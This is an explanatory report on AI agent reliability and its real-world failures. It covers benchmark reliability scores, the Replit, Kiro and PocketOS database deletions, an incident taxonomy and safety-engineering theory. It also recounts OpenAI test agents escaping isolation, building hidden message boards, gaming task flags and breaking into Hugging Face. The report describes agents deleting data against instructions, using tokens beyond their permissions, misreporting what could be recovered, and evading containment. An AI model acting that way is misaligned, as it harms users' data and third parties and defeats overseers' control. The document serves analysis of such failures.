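| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
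| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
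| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that, across both sets of tasks, the 15 models range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

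Whether the improvements are small depends partly on the scale. Even the worst model scores 0.69 for reliability, because nearly every model does well on robustness and an agent can be consistent by failing consistently, so reliability has much less room to rise than accuracy. On τ-bench, the distance from a perfect score shrank from 0.30 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.11 for GPT-5.5, which is substantial progress. The case for slow progress is stronger on GAIA, where Gemini's accuracy rose by almost 24 percentage points between versions 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro while its reliability rose by 0.04, and the team found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

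Some of the progress on τ-bench may also be smaller than it seems. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 the largest gain was in predictability, and that score rises automatically when an overconfident agent becomes more accurate. An agent that always reported 95% confidence would score about 0.64 if it succeeded 60% of the time and 0.82 if it succeeded 80% of the time, even though it was no better at recognising its failures. GPT-5.5 did get better at this, though. Given one successful run and one failed run, it reported higher confidence in the successful one 72% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and the 50% expected from guessing.

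The samples are small too. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the accuracy figures for the 26 airline tasks are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests that Princeton scored only three. If so, the rise in outcome consistency from GPT-5.2 (0.795) to GPT-5.5 (0.829) reflects just one more task with the same result every time. GPT-5.5's safety score would be based on five runs that broke a rule, far too few to estimate how often rare disasters happen. Using so few runs also makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0, but would score 0.33 on average over three runs.

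Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested agents on only two sets of tasks and used one software framework around the model for each, so another framework might have produced different results. The model that judged safety can make mistakes. The choice of metrics is also partly subjective, though the team made it before running the experiments.

The newer results come from the same team, so they are not an independent replication. Since the February 2026 preprint, the team has added newer models and corrected its consistency formula, which had given 0 to every task with mixed results. It also closed loopholes in GAIA. Some agents had gone straight to websites that published the answers, and the answers were also in a folder that agents could open. The test software also had faults that lowered scores. Every task with a certain type of spreadsheet had failed because a component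 was missing. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% described in *New Paper* are based on the old formula and are out of date, but the team says the overall trend still holds after the corrections.

An agent that is always right is also consistent, so greater accuracy could eventually make agents reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, but they think that unsupervised work with high stakes would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They admit that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability within three years, but they expect the curve to flatten, because going from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They more or less acknowledge that this is a guess, and METR's rapidly lengthening horizons are some evidence against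 it. For now, the best agents fail at about a fifth of these tasks, so they are still some way from 99.9% accuracy.

### People make mistakes too

It would be unreasonable to expect agents to be perfect when nobody expects that of staff. A company that doesn't use an agent usually gives the work to a person, who will also make mistakes. An agent that errs in 2% of cases could be an improvement on an employee who errs in 4%.

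Existing tests provide little evidence about whether people or AI agents make more mistakes. People typically get over 90% of GAIA questions right, while Gemini 3.5 Flash got 79.2%. But GAIA consists of questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI systems, so the gap probably exaggerates people's advantage in ordinary work. METR's time horizons don't show who errs more either, because METR calculates human times from successful attempts. A task that half the professionals failed could therefore have the same length as one they all completed. Rabanser and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show how a tired customer service worker would score if the same refund request arrived five times.

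A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and the same information. METR's professionals came to each task without background knowledge. That was fair to the agents, but in most jobs an employee knows things like which customer always pays late or which old server nobody may touch. An agent in its first week at a company should perhaps be compared with a new employee. A company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee should compare the agent with that employee.

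The work of people and agents should also be checked in the same way before it is compared. A programmer's code often goes through automatic tests and a colleague's review before customers see it. If a company compares this code with an agent's unreviewed work, it will mostly measure the effect of review. The comparison can also favor the agent, if a user corrects its mistakes and the agent gets credit for the result. Rabanser and colleagues think human review allowed coding assistants to spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

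Authority matters for a similar reason. Few companies would let a new customer service worker issue unlimited refunds or delete customer records, which limits the harm that worker's mistakes can do. An agent with an administrator's login might make fewer mistakes and still do more harm. A comparison of the two should therefore give them the same permissions, or at least count the difference in permissions as part of the risk.

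Even a fair comparison of averages can hide how bad the worst mistake is. In an invented example, a person makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and each costs US$50 to fix. An agent doing the same tasks makes only five mistakes, but one costs US$800 and the other four cost US$50 each. The total is US$1,000 in both cases. A large retailer could reasonably choose the agent for its speed. A small firm that couldn't absorb the US$800 loss might prefer the person, especially if the worst mistake were losing its only customer database.

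Mistakes by agents are also more likely to happen together. If a hundred clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new refund policy, usually at most two will get it wrong, and a colleague may notice. If a hundred copies of one model replace them, and the copies share whatever flaw leads to the misreading, there is a 99% chance that none of them misread it and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of errors is one in both cases. Real copies behave less uniformly than this, as their poor consistency shows. But Toloka found that even rival companies' models share failures, which suggests that buying from several suppliers would only partly solve the problem. Because agents work faster than people, they could also process many more refunds before anyone noticed the mistake.

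## How an agent's mistake becomes serious damage

An agent's mistake usually does serious damage only if the agent draws a wrong conclusion about its task or surroundings, it has permission to act on that conclusion, the action can't be undone, and no person or system stops it in time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent draws a wrong conclusion in 100 of 10,000 tasks. In 20 of those cases it has enough access to do something harmful, two of the 20 harmful actions can't be undone, and someone stops one of the two. That leaves one case of serious damage. Halving the share of cases that get through any one stage would halve the expected damage.

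In practice, the conditions tend to occur together. A login with full control of a company's systems lets an agent act on more of its mistakes, and may also let it delete the backups needed to repair them. If the agent can now act on 80 of its 100 wrong conclusions and 40% of those actions are irreversible, the same arithmetic gives 16 cases of serious damage, even though the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

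### Where the path can break

Better models draw fewer wrong conclusions, but a company can also reduce how much an agent has to guess. If a disk's label shows that it holds live customer data, the agent doesn't have to work this out from a string of letters and digits. The company can tell the agent to ask when it is unsure, but this works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and agents often don't.

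Permissions can block an action even when the agent has decided to take it. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, but an agent that has only been told not to delete it still can. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against other requests. Software limits can also fail, as the Hugging Face breach showed, but a misunderstanding alone usually isn't enough to get past one.

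A way to undo an agent's actions has to be in place before the agent makes a mistake. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing the cache of a single project when it deleted a user's entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. If the system had kept deleted files for two days, the same command would have caused only an inconvenience.

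People can stop an agent only if they notice the problem, have enough time to respond and have a control that works. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment at Meta who watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. The repeated stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. In another of their cases, nobody noticed the problem. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and over 170 applications were released with the flaw. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

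### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent should change neither code nor data, and had repeated the instruction. The agent deleted his production database anyway. (Production is the live version of a system, as opposed to the copies that programmers use for development and testing.)

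Lemkin described the incident publicly, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. It is less clear why the agent did it. The agent wrote to Lemkin that it had acted without permission during a freeze, but a language model generates such an account after the event, from the conversation so far, so the account is weak evidence of what led to the command.

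The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database from an earlier version. He tried, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

Replit responded by starting to separate development and production databases automatically. It also said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan changes without making them. Both measures limit what the agent can do, whereas Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation and left the agent with the access it needed to break it.

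### Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent made by Amazon, and engineers at the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use it too. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour AWS outage the previous December. The newspaper said Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

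Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a service for analysing AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also objects to the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

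Both sides accept that Cost Explorer was interrupted in mainland China in December and that an AI tool was involved, although Amazon called this a coincidence. The claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment rests on unnamed sources. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, while Ubergizmo (2026) reports that an engineer granted it administrative access without requiring peer review. In either case, no second person had to approve the change.

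Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's could both be right. Misconfigured access explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it tried to. An ordinary script with the same access would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that command into it. An engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, so it matters whether agents make it more often than engineers. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders would need its figures to check.

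Another incident involved a different Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, according to Ubergizmo. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon again blamed user error and said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It adds that neither incident came close to the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took ChatGPT and many other services offline.

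In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an Amazon spokesperson said the company restored Cost Explorer and then made peer review mandatory for production access, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If Amazon is right that no customer asked about the interruption, the harm was small for a 13-hour outage.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway.

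To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also removed the backups that Crane could see. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

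Railway confirms much of this story. In a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. The agent's reasoning is less certain. In its written "confession", it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

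Crane also treats the confession as proof that the agent broke its safety rules. But the rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which change a project's code history, unless the user asks for them. It doesn't mention the command the agent ran, although a person would probably see that deleting a production database is worse, and the agent acknowledged this in its confession. Crane says his own project rules also applied, and he concludes that written instructions can't be the only layer of protection.

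Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered limited tokens. Crane says that every Railway token has complete control and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that its website did not make these options obvious. As he describes them, these tokens limit where a program can act, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. A token for managing the live service's web addresses would have needed access to production, so it might still have been able to delete the production database.

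The deletion most likely happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident and describes rental customers arriving on Saturday morning to find no record of their bookings. Others, including the blogger wowhow in *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds*, place the deletion on 25 April. They may have confused it with the date of Crane's post, which *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives as 25 April.

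PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway had kept separate offsite backups for disasters. According to TechRound, Railway's founder said the recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers started work, so most of the delay must have come before then.

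Some accounts still describe the situation before the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure seems to come from Crane's post, but there it is how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, not how long the service was down.

Railway's website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends the 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of its tokens clearer. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself. That would protect better against some mistakes, but it would also interrupt ordinary scripts that run unattended. A delay lets those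 scripts continue and gives people time to reverse a mistake.

Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. That matters because Railway's fix protects only data on Railway, and the same agent could find a token for another company's systems.

### The taxonomy of 695 incidents

Each of these cases could be unusual, so it helps to compare them with a larger collection. Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between an agent and the people who used or encountered it, which left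 695.

They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection. If the sample is representative, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or roughly a quarter of the total. None of the 23 required a new category, which is some evidence that the categories are broad enough.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident could belong to several. They coded autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent took the lead while a person delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones.

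| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI system, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
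| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure too late to prevent its effects | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
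| Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or skills | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but they take different forms. In a typical case of undetected failure at low autonomy, the consulting firm Deloitte sold an Australian government department a report containing invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them by reading the published report. At high autonomy, Lovable's faulty login check became part of working applications, and there was no document that a reader could have found suspicious.

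Of the 60 incidents in which people lacked time to intervene, 54 occurred at high autonomy, a larger share than for any other mode. This fits the PocketOS case, in which the agent finished before anyone could react. But the counts cover only reported failures, and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from press coverage or newer products.

Wang and colleagues argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than whether it happens. Their data can't establish this, because a failure mode could occur at both levels of autonomy and still be much rarer or much less harmful at one of them. They developed their categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents, which they admit partly explains why the high-autonomy incidents needed no category of their own. They also acknowledge that if Operator had only been able to report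 prices, the journalist's search for eggs would have produced a list rather than a purchase.

Their argument about permissions is stronger. At Amazon, the two-person approval rule failed because the agent acted with an engineer's authority. A company that adds an approval step therefore also has to keep the agent from inheriting the right to approve.

### Which failures users notice

Incident records leave out most failures that users deal with by themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for these failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They studied "delegation failures", in which an agent does its work in a way the user did not expect or want, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. They developed 23 categories of failure from the posts, including ignoring instructions,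 falsely claiming to have done work, and continuing to run without making progress.

They then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant first described a failure from memory, then considered five of the 23 categories, each illustrated by a scenario of about 150 words. For each category, they said whether they had experienced such a failure and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how willing they would be to delegate again. This gave 365 ratings, with 14 to 17 people rating each category.

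Participants did not readily recall the failures they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific delegation failure unprompted, and their accounts covered 14 categories. After they had read the scenarios, each of the 23 was reported by at least one person who had experienced it. A company that asks its staff whether they have had any problems with an agent may therefore hear about only some of those problems.

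The most common failures were fairly mild. Fifteen of 17 participants had seen an agent agree with them despite evidence to the contrary. Only five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and one of 14 had known it to expose private information. Participants rated these last two failures as the most serious, at 4.24 and 4.14 out of 5. Across all categories, they tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61).

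This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users to notice failures. But the survey measured how noticeable people thought a failure would be, not how often they caught one. Hidden failures may also seem more serious simply because they are hidden. Each category had so few respondents that one more "yes" would change a prevalence figure by six or seven percentage points.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users know practical ways to deal with such failures. The sample may also explain part of this result, because it included only people who used agents often and so left out anyone who had given up on them after losing a database.

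The most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of those proposed. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one preferred better instructions or more checking. Rewriting an instruction is quick, so it is a sensible remedy for everyday annoyances. But Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents instructions, and had no limit on what the agents could access. People could therefore learn habits from small failures that don't protect them from large ones.

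### Normal accidents and high reliability

Engineers and sociologists were studying how small errors become disasters long before AI agents existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water the reactor needed.

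Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents likely. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not expect and can't easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a mix-up over a course. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that in such systems some serious accidents were inevitable, or "normal", even if rare. Extra safety devices might not help, because they add parts that can interact.

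Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run dangerous and complicated systems with remarkably few accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations* and studied examples in aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. Such organisations train constantly, keep spare capacity, and let the people closest to a problem make decisions about it. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed this research further, tell of a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck. The ship redirected its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day the sailor received a commendation rather than a punishment that would have taught others to keep quiet.

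Defenders of Perrow answer that a good record doesn't prove a system safe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of US nuclear weapons, which had never gone off by accident. He found a series of alarming near misses and showed that the organisations involved had often failed to learn from them.

PocketOS had both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling. A token for managing web addresses could also delete a disk, and deleting the disk made its backups disappear from the customer's screen, although offsite copies survived. Crane says he did not know what the token could do, and for more than a day he did not know whether his data still existed. The agent added to the complexity by using a token from an unrelated file for a staging task. The coupling was very tight because a single command took effect immediately.

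High-reliability research draws attention to precautions the companies had not taken. If PocketOS had practised restoring its data without Railway's volume backups, it would have discovered that its newest separate copy was three months old. Railway had already decided that people needed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but had left an older API route without that protection. An organisation preoccupied with failure would have looked for such routes before an agent used one.

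Perrow's theory explains more of this case, mainly through tight coupling. High-reliability practices depend on trained people who notice trouble and have time to respond, and nine seconds was too short for even an attentive employee. A small software company also can't afford to train and staff itself like an aircraft carrier. Perrow's pessimism fits less well, because the tight coupling was a feature of one command, and Railway removed it within about a week without simplifying the rest of the system. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so if the command had included the delay that already existed on Railway's website, he would have had nearly 48 hours left to undo the deletion.

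## Why safeguards arrive after deployment

Railway closed the gap in its API about a week after an agent used it to delete PocketOS's database. By then, the public had known for nine months that a coding agent with enough access could delete a live database, because Lemkin had described Replit's agent doing so. Replit and Railway each changed their own products, but some customers of other hosting companies may still have neither protection. So the safeguard delay for this type of failure is at least nine months and probably hasn't ended.

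Before a safeguard is in place, somebody has to notice the failure, tell the people it could affect, design a measure and persuade firms to adopt it. In an invented example, noticing takes two months, disclosure one month, designing a fix two weeks and general adoption a year. Engineers who designed the fix twice as fast would shorten the total delay of fifteen and a half months by one week.

### Hard to foresee, then hard to change

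In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Railway faced this problem on a small scale. It could easily have added the confirmation step that Crane wanted before its API had any customers, but by 2026 the step would have interrupted scripts that customers relied on.

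Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, since some will turn out to be wrong. His dilemma explains only some of agents' failures. Hardly anyone expected hundreds of agents in separate tests to start working together, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But security engineers had told companies for decades to give a program only the access it needs, and the harm from ignoring that advice was easy to foresee.

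Institutions may take years to respond to a harm, even when everyone can see it. The sociologist William Ogburn called this "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machines were injuring large numbers of American factory workers by the late nineteenth century, but most states passed compensation laws only in the 1910s. Until then, an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Ogburn's idea describes the pattern but doesn't explain why one institution adjusts in five years and another in forty, though money is usually part of the reason.

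### Who pays for caution

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safeguard costs a company US$100,000 a year in lost time and prevents damage that averages US$300,000 a year. The safeguard is worth having overall. But if US$60,000 of the damage would fall on the company and the other US$240,000 on its customers and on strangers, the company is US$40,000 a year better off without it. If a law made the company pay for all the damage, it would be US$200,000 a year better off with the safeguard. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear.

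The break-in at Hugging Face is a similar case. OpenAI decided how to run the test, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and call in forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which is roughly the slowdown it had avoided before the incident. OpenAI also suffered delays to its research, so it had some incentive to be careful, though probably less than if it had expected to pay for everyone's losses.

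Publishing safety tests has similar economics. The developer pays for the tests and risks bad headlines, while customers and competitors get much of the benefit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, its website lists only four with a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

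Some of these developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the survey doesn't cover agents released since. Many also point to tests of the underlying language model. Leon Staufer, the survey's lead author, objects in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that an agent's tools, memory and policies also affect its safety. The PocketOS deletion supports his point, because testing Claude Opus 4.6 in isolation could not have revealed that a token for managing web addresses could also delete a disk.

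### When a shortcut seems safe

Companies may also stop seeing a risk because nothing has gone wrong yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On several space shuttle flights before 1986, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles came back safely, and each time NASA and its contractor found reasons to classify the damage as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*. In January 1986 the seals failed on a cold morning, and the seven astronauts aboard Challenger died. Vaughan argued that the engineers' idea of what was normal had shifted a little with each flight, and that they had not knowingly broken the rules.

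Repeated success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a shortcut has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, there is about a 60% chance that the first 50 uses will go well (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Someone who has let a coding agent work without approval for 50 sessions without a problem may feel sure that doing so is safe, but they would feel just as sure if it were dangerous and they had been lucky.

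### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and, for most of the activity, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

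Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed once they found a way to talk to each other.

The best account of the scale is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an internal service for installing software. About 700 took part in the attack.

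Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores. OpenAI had given a simpler explanation on 21 July, that the models were trying to get the solutions.

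According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers for datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

METR's investigation had limited independence. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say these agents are often unreliable. METR accepted no payment, but it did use about US$400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of its editing decisions were influenced by the possibility that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from exceptions marked in the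 text, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when an AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts flagged it. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in over a weekend, but it did not know whose model was responsible. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, safety filters meant to prevent misuse blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own computers instead.

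OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. That was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and a week after the attack ended.

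### The warnings before July

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. The technical report gives these dates:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- **27 June:** after a security alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
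- **5 July:** following an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and replaced it.
- **7 July:** cybersecurity tests resumed. The next day agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

This partly resembles the normalisation of deviance. On 27 June people saw something that should not have been happening, found an explanation and let the test continue. But the engineers Vaughan studied had discussed the damaged seals for years, while the leaders who handled OpenAI's response on 5 July did not know about the message board on-call staff had seen eight days earlier. A failure to pass on information seems to explain at least as much of what happened as a gradual change in standards.

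OpenAI has since shut down the research model, paused some training and isolated its tests more strictly. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

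OpenAI already used this kind of monitoring on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is better evidence about how they would handle a repeat of the July attack than about what the old monitors would have caught.

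### Time to discovery and disclosure

Nine days was fast compared with some of the other cases. The table covers four disclosures from 2026, all about test failures or other activity inside the developers' own systems. These disclosures give some idea of how long a well-staffed developer can take to find out what its agents have done.

| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Public disclosure | Event to disclosure |
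|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days and 10 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September (government told on 10 September) | 97 days (83 to the government) |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | By late September | Under 5 months |

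The Google entry is the least certain because it rests on a brief mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report about the Medicare breach. The site calls it the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, although Anthropic's cases went back to April.

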